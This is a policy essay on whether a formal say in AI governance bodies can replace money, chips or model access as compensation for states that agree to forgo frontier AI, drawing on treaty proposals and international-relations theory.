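# Voice versus material benefits as compensation for forgoing frontier AI

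## What states would give up and what they could be offered

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Nearly all of it comes from companies in the United States and China. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the two countries' share of the computing power behind frontier AI at about ninety per cent, and all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models also come from these countries. Some researchers think these systems could soon cause vast harm, even human extinction, and have proposed international agreements to limit them. Such an agreement would need the consent of many states that have no frontier AI of their own. Those states may want something in return for promising not to build it, either ever or for a long time.

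Most proposals would compensate states with material benefits: money, computing power, technology or access to AI systems. States could also be offered voice, a formal role in the decisions of the bodies that govern AI. People disagree about how much of the material compensation voice can replace.

### What forgoing frontier AI means

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours a halt. The draft limits how many FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, a developer may use to train one model. Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24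 FLOP, so a state that signed could not train another model on that scale. People could keep using existing systems.

The draft would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s (data-centre chips made by Nvidia) outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. The draft would restrict research that advances frontier AI too.

Other proposals set the threshold elsewhere. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found suggested thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. What a state gives up depends on the threshold and on how long the limit lasts. Most authors expect the limit to end eventually. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the cap, so a state would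 not know when signing how long the cap would last.

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China ask other states to join the agreement. They have a reason to want every state in it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO sign first and then press other states to join.

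States may need compensation to join an agreement because they enjoy much of the safety from other countries' restraint whether or not they sign. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe this as a collective action problem and add that states may stay out for fear of stunting their own AI industries. In a simple model from *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a player chooses between a share in an agreement and a gamble on winning the race outside it, at some risk of catastrophe. Even a player with an 80 per cent chance of winning may prefer to join, and if it does not, the other side can add concessions until it does. The laggard makes these concessions to the leader in the model, whereas here the leader would compensate the laggard.

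States may need little compensation. Scher and colleagues expect most governments to sign once they understand the risks. The inducements would be security and access to AI infrastructure, with sanctions held in reserve to make refusal worse.

### The three material benefits

Dennis and colleagues sort what leading AI states could share into three kinds, which follow the stages of production.

The first is the resources that go into AI: compute (the chips and data centres that train and run it), skilled people, data, and knowledge of training methods. States could pool compute, as they pool money for particle physics at CERN, or subsidise time on rented machines. Compute is awkward as compensation for restraint, because the chips a state receives also bring it closer to building what it promised not to build. Dennis and colleagues cite modelling in which narrowing the gap leads a lagging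 state to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Rented compute is safer for the giver, who can check what the customer runs and cut off access, but this control makes it less attractive to the recipient.

The second kind is access to finished systems. This can come through applications, interfaces that let other software call a model, or weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with enough hardware can run. Price matters especially in low-income countries, where a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription came to at least a fifth of average monthly income in January 2025.

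The third kind is a share of the proceeds. Companies could pledge profits above some very high threshold, governments could tax AI firms and raise their aid budgets, or a global fund could hold shares and pay dividends. This is the most flexible of the three kinds because recipients can spend money on whatever they need. But such promises have a poor record. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid.

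Dennis and colleagues warn that leading states could go back on any of these promises, and that a state which had planned around a benefit might then be worse off than if it had never received it. Something similar happened in June 2026, although no treaty promise was broken. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the US Commerce Department told the developer Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody. Allied governments and firms lost a service they relied on, without notice. International access to Fable, the more widely used of the two, returned on 1 July. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode to satellite navigation, where the possibility of Washington denying GPS in a crisis led Europe, Russia and China to spend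 tens of billions of dollars on their own systems.

Dennis and colleagues discuss representation separately from the three benefits, in recommendations near the end of the report, where they urge that low- and middle-income countries take part in decisions about AI. They cite a count of seven recent governance initiatives outside the United Nations, in which the G7 members had joined all seven and 118 countries had joined none. Their argument is mostly about process, since rules written by a few countries tend to miss what the others need. They say that "Sharing Governance" could be an additional form of benefit sharing, but they do not consider how much of the three benefits a government would give up for it.

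### The steps of voice

Voice rises by steps, and an offer of "a say" can mean any of them.

A **hearing** is the right to speak before others decide, and it is worth little if it comes late. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the Council of Europe's AI committee in 2025, after the committee's treaty had opened for signature (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

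A **seat** is membership of the body. It brings papers, advance notice and a place in the bargaining, but may not include full voting rights. *The Moonshot*, by the policy writer Anton Leicht (2026), sketches a joint frontier AI project for middle powers in which outer members pay in and receive guaranteed access, and only core members have full votes.

With a **vote**, a state's preference counts towards the result. AI treaties would put important decisions to a vote. Under one proposal that Scholefield and colleagues review, the parties would meet at least once a year to reset the training threshold. Finke discusses a treaty that would expire unless a conference voted to extend it.

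A **veto** lets one state stop a decision alone. Finke describes proposals in which signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. Finke's analysis assumes that no such system exists. A treaty can also implicitly give each party a veto over lifting the limits, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, ending a treaty that has no termination provision generally requires the consent of all parties.

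Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, most states that forgo frontier AI would start low on this ladder. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, governs the agreement. States with significant power or particular leverage over AI may join later, but Scher and colleagues want few parties to hold the power to amend the agreement, so that it can adapt quickly.

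### States that could build and states that could not

States that promise to forgo frontier AI would give up very different amounts, depending mainly on whether they could otherwise build it, alone or with partners.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state outside the leading two is credibly on a path to building frontier AI independently. A cluster of 100,000 chips, the standard size in 2026, costs three to five billion dollars and draws 130 to 180 megawatts, compared with about five for Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer. The cost of a final training run has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020.

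Building frontier AI jointly is more plausible than building it alone, but also more disputed. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) holds that mid-sized economies could build competitive models by pooling compute, talent and data. Leicht puts the price at roughly $500 billion over four years, more than half of it for some three million chips, and names the European Union, Canada and Australia as the most likely core members. Leicht also acknowledges that readers may take the plan as proof that it would never work. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) favours shared training runs but doubts that any coalition can match American spending. Five US companies may invest more than $700 billion in 2026, against up to €10 billion of public money for the EU's planned "gigafactories". The money exists in these economies, but governments have not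 committed it. That may still be enough to bargain with, since a government can seek compensation for giving up a project that has only a fair chance of success.

*Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) lists Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Israel and the United Arab Emirates among the states with serious AI programmes. Some of them might have to stop work already under way. Schwab and colleagues class France and Canada as hosting no frontier developer because Mistral's and Cohere's models fall below 10^26 FLOP, but the ban proposed by Scher and colleagues starts at a hundredth of that threshold.

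These states would also lose some standing and protection against the next cut-off. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) interprets Canada's compute strategy partly as a signal that the country is a recognised peer in the field, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* lists more influence in AI governance among the rewards of a joint project. A seat could replace the lost standing, but it would not preserve access to a foreign model during a cut-off.

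A state with no prospect of building frontier AI would lose little today by forgoing it. Woodward and Rogoyski think such a state could afford a domestic facility that runs other people's models, which would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. A training ban would still allow this, though the sixteen-chip rule would bring in inspectors.

Such a state mainly gives up a future option. The compute needed for a given level of performance has been halving about every eight months, and at that rate a training run that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.6 × 10^24 in four years. Matching today's frontier would thus come closer to what ordinary states can afford, and the parties would have to keep lowering the threshold to prevent it. Even a poor state therefore has some interest in who sets the threshold.

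### When a state accepts

The bargain can be written as one condition. A state accepts if

a·M + b·(p·V + S) ≥ C

with all values measured against what the state would have if it refused:

- M is the worth of the material benefits promised, and a is the share of them the state expects to receive.
- V is the worth of the decisions a seat could change, and p is the chance that the seat changes them.
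- S is the worth of standing and fair treatment in themselves, whatever the body decides.
- b is the share of the promised voice the state expects to be real. It should be higher when the offer is a costly signal, one that an insincere party would find too expensive to make.
- C is the net cost of forgoing, after subtracting the safety gained from other states' restraint.

Measuring against refusal is especially important for M. Chatham House, the London think tank, describes a path on which a state commits fully to one superpower's AI ecosystem in exchange for guaranteed access and lower costs. If states that refuse can still take that path, access on similar terms adds nothing to M. Likewise, if the others would hold back anyway, a state gains no safety by signing, and C stays high.

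The numbers below are invented, in billions of dollars, and only show how the condition works.

| | State with a serious AI programme | State without one |
|---|---|---|
| Material benefits promised (M) | 40 | 2 |
| Share expected (a) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Worth of the decisions (V) | 50 | 10 |
| Chance of changing them (p) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Standing and fair treatment (S) | 5 | 2 |
| Share of voice expected to be real (b) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
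| Net cost of forgoing (C) | 60 − 20 = 40 | 4 − 1 = 3 |

For the state with a programme, the material offer is worth 0.6 × 40 = 24 and the voice is worth 0.8 × (5 + 5) = 8. The total of 32 falls short of 40, so the state refuses. The leading states could close the gap either by making their material promises more believable, raising a from 0.6 to 0.8, or by offering a stronger vote, raising p to 0.3. With no material benefits, p would have to reach 0.9, and few states have that much power in any international body.

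The state without a programme gets 1.2 from the material offer and 0.8 × (1 + 2) = 2.4 from voice. The total of 3.6 exceeds its cost of 3, so it accepts. Voice covers four-fifths of its cost, compared with one-fifth for the first state. This result depends heavily on the assumption that standing does not grow in proportion to the programme a state gives up. If S for the first state were 15 instead of 5, it would accept too.

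The condition simplifies by giving p a single value. A veto pushes p close to one for changes a state wants to block but doesn't raise it for changes the state wants to pass. The condition also treats the two kinds of compensation as separate, but a vote over how chips are shared could make the promise of chips more believable, so voice could raise a as well as p. A government that cares mainly about keeping its supply of chips might want a seat for that reason alone.

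## The view that a fair say can stand in for much of the payment

Some scholars of international law and politics hold that states accept limits more readily when they have a real part in making them. If so, leading AI states could offer forgoing states a say in how AI is governed and pay them much less in money, chips or access. The case for this rests on four scholars who wrote about older treaties and alliances. In its strongest form it has five premises:

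1. A state that forgoes frontier AI loses what it could have gained by building it. It also becomes more exposed to the states that keep the lead, which could dominate it or abandon it.
2. Money, chips and access make up for the lost gains. They do little about the exposure and may add to it, because the supplier can stop supplying.
3. A formal part in decisions, together with limits that the leading states accept on themselves, reduces the exposure.
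4. Governments also feel some obligation to accept rules that come out of a fair process, apart from what they gain by them.
5. For many states, exposure and unfair treatment make up much of what they would want payment for.

It follows that these states would accept restraint for a much smaller payment if they also got a real say. The political scientists G. John Ikenberry and Joseph Grieco provide most of the support for premise 3, and the lawyer Thomas Franck and the political scientist Ian Hurd provide most of it for premise 4. How much money a seat could save depends on premise 5, and none of these four scholars measured it.

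### Why states obey rules that nobody enforces

In *Legitimacy in the International System*, Franck (1988) asked why most states keep most international rules most of the time, sometimes against their short-term interest, when hardly anyone can punish them for breaking one. Franck argued that some rules exert a "compliance pull". A rule has this pull when states believe that its makers and judges followed what Franck, in *Fairness in International Law and Institutions*, calls "right process".

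Franck thinks the pull also works on states that are still deciding whether to agree to a draft. For compensation, this matters more than the pull to obey, because states decide what compensation they will accept before they sign. The evidence is that diplomats nearly always answer a claim about fairness with a rival account of what is fair, and hardly ever ask why fairness is relevant. But they can also argue this way for tactical reasons.

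A dispute from the 1980s shows both the pull and its limits. Nicaragua was preparing to sue the United States at the International Court of Justice. The United States had accepted the Court's jurisdiction except over domestic matters, and had reserved the right to decide which matters were domestic. State Department lawyers considered invoking this reservation but chose not to, which Franck takes as some support for the idea that the clause carried an implied duty of good faith. They challenged the Court's authority on other grounds instead, and in January 1985 the department announced that the dispute was political and unsuitable for a court. The rule influenced which arguments the government would make, but the government still refused to let the Court judge its policy.

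Franck names four properties that strengthen the pull:

- **Determinacy** is clarity about what the rule requires. A 1958 convention let states claim the seabed as far out as they could exploit it, which Franck thinks was hardly a rule at all. The 1982 convention gave distances.
- **Symbolic validation** is the use of ceremony and other signs that a rule comes from a proper authority.
- **Coherence** is consistency, so that like cases get like treatment.
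- **Adherence** is conformity with the community's deeper rules about how to make rules, such as the rule that only consent can restrict a sovereign state.

Franck's list does not include seats or votes. A training limit in FLOP would be highly determinate, and it would also be coherent if it applied to every country alike. States would have consented to it by signing. An agreement drafted in Washington and Beijing could therefore exert a good deal of pull on states that never sat on its council. Franck's theory supports asking for consent and applying rules evenly, but it only indirectly supports the idea that a vote can replace money.

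Franck also treats fairness as a combination of two independent variables, legitimacy and distributive justice, and compares combining them to deciding how much Merlot to add to the Cabernet in a Bordeaux. This leaves room for some trade-off between process and payment, but it doesn't suggest that states would be content with process alone.

In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, Hurd argues that a state may obey a rule because it fears punishment (coercion), because it calculates that obeying serves it better than any alternative (self-interest), or because it believes it ought to (legitimacy). In an AI agreement, sanctions would work through coercion and material benefits through self-interest. Voice would work through both self-interest and legitimacy. Even a purely self-interested government would want a vote that could change the training threshold, but the fairness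 of the process matters in itself only to a government that cares how others treat it.

Coercion requires constant surveillance, and compliance drops when surveillance lapses. States that comply out of self-interest keep recalculating whether to stay, and leave when they find a better option. A state that regards a rule as legitimate stops recalculating, because the rule has become part of how it understands its own interests. Such legitimacy would be valuable for a limit on AI, since breaking the limit would become cheaper every year as training methods improve.

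However, Hurd adds that legitimacy takes more resources than coercion in the short run, and that most social structures begin in coercion or self-interest and become legitimate later, if they ever do. A new AI body would have had no time to build legitimacy by the time governments decided what compensation to ask for. Voice might therefore do more to sustain an agreement years later than to reduce what states ask for at the start.

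Hurd also explains that the evidence is hard to interpret because all three motives lead to the same behaviour, so a high rate of compliance cannot show which one is at work, and because governments' stated reasons are unreliable. For example, Franck's 1988 article describes the State Department's opposition in 1987 to a bill that would have let American courts try foreign diplomats for violent crimes. The department objected that the law would violate the country's international obligations and that other governments would retaliate. The first objection is about legitimacy and the second about self-interest, and either would have been enough reason to oppose the bill.

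### The bargain after 1945

In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) asks what a state does with the sudden power it gains by winning a great war. It can dominate weaker states, abandon them, or try to build an order that they will support. Building such an order can preserve the winner's advantages for longer, but weaker states will hesitate to join because they fear domination or abandonment.

Ikenberry's solution is a trade in which the leading state accepts limits on how it uses its power and works through institutions where the others can be heard. In return, the others commit themselves to an order that favours the leader. Over time, the leader needs fewer resources to get its way, and the weaker states know that losing one dispute won't mean losing everything. Ikenberry calls this limiting the "returns to power". The United States made this trade on the largest scale between 1944 and 1951,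 when it led the creation of the Bretton Woods financial institutions, the United Nations, NATO and the alliance with Japan.

Much of the voice in Ikenberry's account was informal. He attributes the "voice opportunities" to the American domestic system, whose openness let other governments see how Washington made its decisions and try to influence them. He also argues that democracies make more believable commitments, and blames the weakness of the 1815 settlement partly on rulers, such as Tsar Alexander of Russia, who could not bind themselves. The argument applies only partly to AI because one of the two leading states is China, where foreign governments have fewer ways to follow and influence decisions. They would need more formal rights there to get the same reassurance.

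Grieco reached a similar conclusion from neo-realism, a school of thought that expects less from institutions. Neo-realists explain what states do mainly by the distribution of power, and would expect a weaker state to avoid tying itself to a stronger one. Grieco (1995), in *The Maastricht Treaty, Economic and Monetary Union and the neo-realist research programme*, tries to explain why Germany's partners nevertheless agreed to share a currency with it. He proposes the voice-opportunity thesis, which holds that when states have a common interest in cooperating, the weaker ones will seek rules that give them an effective say, so that the strongest cannot simply dominate them. A say is effective if it regularly changes what the institution does.

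Under the existing European Monetary System, governments kept their exchange rates close together, and Germany's central bank largely set the monetary policy the others had to follow. In the planned monetary union, each country's central-bank governor would have a vote on a common policy. France would give up its currency, but it had already lost much of its freedom to set interest rates, and it would gain a share in decisions Germany had been making alone.

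This is probably the closest parallel to a state that will have to live with foreign AI whether or not it signs anything. Yet a vote was not enough for Denmark, which approved the Maastricht Treaty in 1993 only with an opt-out from monetary union, or for Britain, which also ratified with an opt-out. Grieco's thesis also concerns partners whose cooperation the strongest state needs. It predicts that they will ask for voice, but not that they will ask for less money once they have it.

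### The objection from aid and security guarantees

The order that Ikenberry describes also came with large material benefits. Western Europe received Marshall Plan aid, and American forces protected Western Europe and Japan against the Soviet Union. Ikenberry acknowledges this in *Crisis of the Old Order*, the opening chapter of a later book, where he describes security, stability and open markets as "services" that the United States provided to other states. If these services were what persuaded the allies, voice may have been a minor addition to a bargain that they would have accepted anyway. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, doubts that institutions such as NATO and the World Trade Organization limit a dominant power at all. If he is right, the allies received less voice than Ikenberry thinks.

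Ikenberry concedes that the Soviet threat makes it hard to judge how much the institutions mattered during the Cold War, so he looks at what happened afterwards. Many neo-realists expected NATO to weaken and Germany and Japan to start balancing against American power. Instead, relations stayed stable, and cooperation grew in some areas.

This reply deals with the Soviet threat better than with the payments. The United States went on protecting its allies and buying their exports after 1991. Ikenberry mentions two rival explanations, one that Washington used its material resources to co-opt and reassure the allies, and the other that American power was too great to balance against. Both of these and his own explanation predict that the allies would stay. Their staying is also weak evidence of what it cost to bring them in.

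A better reply is that voice made the material benefits worth more. A promise of protection is worth little if the protector may leave, and an ally with a place in the command structure has more reason to believe that the protector will stay. If so, without the institutions the allies might have demanded more aid or more troops on their soil. But the claim that voice makes payment more valuable is weaker than the claim that voice can replace payment.

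Glaser (2019) also criticizes accounts of the liberal order for explaining relations among its members but neglecting relations with states outside it. An AI agreement would have to win over outsiders, including some that distrust the United States. Ikenberry does offer one relevant case, arguing that Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany in NATO partly because Western institutions made the West less likely to exploit the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union had no vote in NATO. On this account, it was reassured by its rivals' restraint, which leading AI states could also show by stopping their own training runs.

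### Why the view may suit AI

Voice has one clear advantage over chips and model weights because a state cannot use a vote to train a model. Dennis and colleagues warned that sharing compute might draw a lagging state into the race. A council seat carries much less of this risk, though it may carry some. If the council resets the training threshold, its members would need to know which new methods make the old threshold unsafe, and this is close to knowing how to get around it. The council could restrict such material to a small technical committee, but most members would then vote with less information.

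Rules about AI would also affect states that have no AI industry. Lifting the limit would expose every country to the effects of the new systems, and rules about how deployed models must behave would apply wherever people use them. In the notation of the previous section, V (the worth of the decisions a seat could change) may be considerable even for a state with a small C (the cost of forgoing frontier AI). This is true of few bargains over money or trade.

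Finally, voice addresses the fear of another cut-off like the one in June 2026. A vote on the rules for suspending access would offer a state some protection if the leading states respected it, while more access without such a vote would only make the state more dependent.

### What the view has to show

To succeed, the view must show that voice lowers the material price of restraint. Rearranging the earlier condition gives the smallest material promise, M*, that a state would accept:

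M* = (C − b·(p·V + S)) / a

Voice therefore reduces the necessary promise by b·(p·V + S)/a. The formula divides by a because states discount material promises. If a state expects to receive only 60 per cent of what others promise, believable voice worth $6 billion replaces $10 billion of promises.

With the invented numbers used earlier, the state with a serious AI programme would need a promise of about $67 billion without voice and $53 billion with it, a fifth less. The state with no programme would need $5 billion without voice and $1 billion with it. If voice also made the material promise more believable, the first state would accept an even smaller promise, which would save money for a leading state that meant to keep its word anyway.

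Much of the evidence for fair process concerns whether parties feel better about a bargain after making it, or keep to it more faithfully, rather than whether they will accept less payment. Psychologists have found such effects in individuals. Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk (2024), in *How Do International Organizations Elicit Compliance?*, found that officials of international organisations expect them in states too. Better compliance would be valuable in an AI agreement, but a government can demand full payment and still comply more willingly because it has a vote.

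States may also insist on a fair process but refuse to trade it off against money. Senior negotiators interviewed for Albin's *Getting to Fairness* said that fairness was not their main aim, but that they almost always had to take it into account to reach an agreement. The 1999 trade talks in Seattle failed partly because developing countries would not take up the rich countries' new subjects before there was progress on textiles and farm goods. An unfair agenda can evidently make a negotiation fail, but a fair one doesn't necessarily lead participants to accept smaller material benefits. In Seattle, the developing countries wanted control of the agenda largely to get better access to markets.

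The most direct evidence would be a government that lowered its material demands when others offered it more say, or two similar states that accepted the same limit for different amounts of compensation because one had more voice. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a reason not to expect a fair say to replace too much of the payment. Albin counts it among the most successful environmental agreements and thinks it balanced several principles of fairness, but developing countries still received financial and technical help and a ten-year exemption from the cuts. They might have asked for more if the terms had seemed less fair, but we can't infer how much more from the treaty's success.

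## The view that only material benefits buy restraint

A state that forgoes frontier AI may lose economic growth, military capability and independence from foreign suppliers. A vote on an AI council provides none of these, so skeptics doubt that it can replace much of the material compensation. They expect governments to ask for something that makes up the loss directly.

The losses could be large. Finke assumes that governments negotiating a limit would expect unrestricted AI to bring a substantial and lasting rise in growth rates. In an economy of $2 trillion, growing at 3 per cent a year instead of 2 would add about $250 billion to annual output after ten years. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's blueprint for joint AI development, states that rely on American or Chinese systems risk cut-offs and worse terms of trade, while states that avoid these systems fall behind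 economically and militarily.

Money can replace lost growth, and a promise of military protection can replace some lost military capability. But no material benefit restores independence, and access to a foreign model reduces it further. Governments often trade one kind of thing for another, so a vote could be worth something even if it produces no growth. A better argument for the material view is that one vote among many has a small chance of changing decisions, so to a state with a serious AI programme it may be worth far less than what the state gives up.

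Some evidence from other treaties supports the view. Scholefield and colleagues cite a finding that treaties have been more effective when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. But this finding is about what treaties achieved, not what persuaded states to sign them. And trade treaties may do better because their members already wanted to trade.

### What the proposals offer and demand

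*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that comply with the safeguards of an international AI agency. To qualify, a state would have to regulate frontier training at home and keep track of its chips. The regulation could include risk assessments before large training runs, protection against theft, audits of data centres and safety tests before release. Belfield thinks withholding chips would be effective because states can't usefully stockpile them, as new generations make old chips uncompetitive within years or even months.

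Chips are worth less as compensation when the limit a state accepts is stricter. Belfield asks states to regulate frontier training but not to give it up, so a certified state could train frontier models on its chips, which is a major reason to want them. A state that had promised not to train such models could use the chips only to run existing models and train smaller ones.

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, use access to markets instead. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions rather than companies. To be certified, a jurisdiction would need laws that meet minimum standards and the capacity to enforce them. For example, the standards could require licences for models above 10^24 FLOP, for firms that train with large amounts of compute, and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.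 Other states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export chips to those jurisdictions. Governments that could not afford their own AI regulator could ask the organisation to monitor firms for them.

The model is civil aviation, where the US regulator can ban a country's airlines if the country's safety oversight falls short of international standards. Governments therefore have a strong reason to meet those standards. Trager and colleagues would go further, with an agreement that could require every certified state to write the trade restrictions into its own law. Enforcement would then happen by default, and states would have to act together to avoid it. But such an agreement would be harder to start, and it could collapse if a few large markets left.

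Both proposals work mainly by making refusal worse. In the condition for acceptance given earlier, this is equivalent to making the offer better, because M (the worth of the material benefits) is measured against what a state gets if it refuses. But a state may feel differently about a threat than about a better offer, and a threat could make S (the worth of standing and fair treatment) negative. Belfield expects critics to say that the agreement unfairly divides states into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not, as they say of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it.

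The United States could also offer benefits directly, in return for a promise to stop high-risk development or to join a coalition with common safety rules. These benefits could include money, a stake in an AI investment fund, new electricity grids, monitored use of models not sold to the public, or protection against attack.

Of these offers, aid and monitored model access improve a state's position without making it much stronger relative to the giver. Model weights, offensive weapons and a veto over how the giver develops frontier AI shift the balance of power towards the recipient. The line between sharing benefits and sharing power is blurry, since a very large payment that the giver can't take back also strengthens the recipient. But a state with a serious AI programme may insist on a share of power, because it would otherwise depend on the goodwill of a partner that keeps getting stronger.

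This distinction is a problem for the claim that only material benefits can buy restraint. An advisory seat gives such a state little power, so it may secure very little restraint. A veto gives the state a lot of power and may secure more restraint than aid would.

### How the outside option sets the price

A state will not agree to forgo frontier AI for less than it could get by refusing. For many mid-sized economies, the best alternative to buying foreign AI is probably a joint project like the one in the Oxford Martin blueprint.

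The blueprint compares four strategies: importing closed models, adopting open ones, backing a national champion, and building frontier models jointly. It concludes that only the joint project would let these states compete at the frontier and protect their sovereignty at a manageable cost. They would start far behind. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had AI computing power equivalent to 79,000 H100s, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. But the EU plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027.

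The blueprint projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that a leading compute cluster will cost about $21 billion, up from $3 billion. Leading companies may pay for several runs and clusters a year, which partly explains why Leicht's estimate for a joint project is so much higher, at $500 billion over four years.

Suppose that a state could still buy foreign AI after signing. Before counting the safety it gains from other states' restraint, forgoing frontier AI would cost it

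max(I, q·J − K) − I

where I is the worth of buying foreign AI, J is the worth to the state of a successful joint project, q is the chance of success and K is the state's share of the cost. The numbers below are again invented, in billions of dollars, with I = 30, J = 300 and K = 30. The safety gained is worth 20, as for the state with a serious programme in the earlier example.

| Chance that the project succeeds (q) | Worth of the project (q·J − K) | Cost of forgoing before safety | Net cost (C) |
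|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 90 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 0 | −20 |

A modest change in the project's chance of success greatly changes how much compensation the state needs. At 40 per cent, it needs compensation worth 40. At 20 per cent, the project is no better than buying foreign AI, and the state gains by signing even without compensation.

A project can therefore increase the compensation its members can demand for stopping, even if it never produces a frontier model. According to the blueprint, even a project that did not lead the field would strengthen its members in negotiations over AI. Governments that expect compensation for stopping thus have a perverse incentive to start a project or speed up an existing one.

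Leading states could lower q instead of paying more. The blueprint's plan relies, according to its notes, on continued access to advanced hardware, much of which American companies sell. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would direct its non-proliferation efforts mainly at states outside the agreement, starting with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If such controls worked, a leading state might get restraint from many countries for little money.

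This may not work for long, because the United States cannot control the chip supply alone. Belfield's agreement would need the active participation of Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and these states could demand payment both for enforcing the controls and for forgoing frontier AI themselves.

Controls can also push states towards other suppliers. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, criticised an American rule of January 2025, since rescinded, that sorted countries into tiers for chip exports. It warned that the rule might encourage an alternative set of AI technologies led by China. It named Malaysia, India and Indonesia among the countries whose AI plans depended on getting more compute.

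Controls also weaken with time. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models what happens after someone has demonstrated a new AI capability. Hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads, so the capability gets cheaper to reproduce and more actors find it worth acquiring. Export controls only delay this by raising the cost for a while. In the terms used here, K falls and q rises, so the payment needed to secure restraint grows even if nobody changes policy, and a payment that satisfies a state this year may not be enough in five years.

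Refusing may also be worth more to a state when most others have accepted, because if everyone else stops, the state that continues could end up with the best AI in the world. Finke considers the case of a non-signatory that was far behind but obtains enough chips to match the signatories. So that signatories could respond, Finke recommends letting them withdraw in extraordinary circumstances at four months' notice, roughly how long the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. Such a clause would make signing less risky, but it would also leave each signatory with an outside option after it had been compensated.

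### Payments that spread the capability

Like chips, model weights could help recipients build the frontier AI they had promised not to build, because a state with a model's weights can modify the model without the giver's permission. A possible precedent is Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s and may have helped some countries towards nuclear weapons.

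The usual reply is that the giver can monitor access. It can keep a model on its own computers, let foreign users send requests, block dangerous requests and watch for misuse. It can also offer models built for one purpose, such as medicine, or models at least a generation behind its best.

Chips are harder to supervise once they are abroad, but Belfield describes several features that manufacturers could build into them:

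- **Location checks** measure how long a chip takes to answer a coded message. A chip that is farther away than it should be takes longer.
- **Networking limits** restrict how fast chips exchange data, which makes it impractical to combine them into a cluster for frontier training.
- **Remote enforcement** makes a chip slow down or stop unless it keeps receiving a signed certificate from another party.
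- **Multiparty control** prevents a frontier training run from starting until every party has approved it.

These features would take time to develop. They would also make the chips less valuable to the recipient, and remote enforcement would give the supplier another way to cut the recipient off. Multiparty control, by contrast, would give the recipient a veto too, if the supplier's own chips were subject to it. In that case, the best way to make a material benefit safe would be to add a strong form of voice.

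Voice can spread dangerous knowledge as well. Trager and colleagues worry that staff of an international AI body could learn technical secrets, and they propose reducing this risk by having each government inspect its own companies. They also note that regulators could use a model's training compute and test scores to estimate how efficient its algorithms are, without seeing the algorithms. Such estimates partly address the earlier worry that council members could not set a threshold without learning how to get around it.

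### Cut-offs and approval at home

Monitored access protects the giver, but it also makes the benefit easy to withdraw. The American order behind the June 2026 cut-off came three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, the order cited national security and a disputed flaw in the model's safeguards. RUSI expects the episode to strengthen the push for sovereign AI in Europe and to lead other countries to rely more on open models, including Chinese ones.

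A cut-off like this means states must be promised more in return for restraint, because they expect to receive a smaller share of what others promise and have more reason to build their own systems. If the state with a serious programme in the earlier example expected to receive only 40 per cent of the promised benefits instead of 60, the promise it would need without voice would rise from about $67 billion to $100 billion, before counting the greater appeal of its own project.

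The giver could instead offer things it cannot take back, such as the weights of an older model or chips with no remote controls, but these do the most to spread the capability. Money paid in advance largely avoids both problems, since the giver cannot withdraw it and inspectors can check that the recipient does not spend it on prohibited training.

However, large payments need approval at home. In the United States, Congress would have to appropriate the money, and voters may object to paying foreign governments not to build something. The government also does not own the leading models, so it would have to buy access from companies or compel them to provide it. Voice is easier to offer because it costs the treasury little, but recipients may value it less for the same reason.

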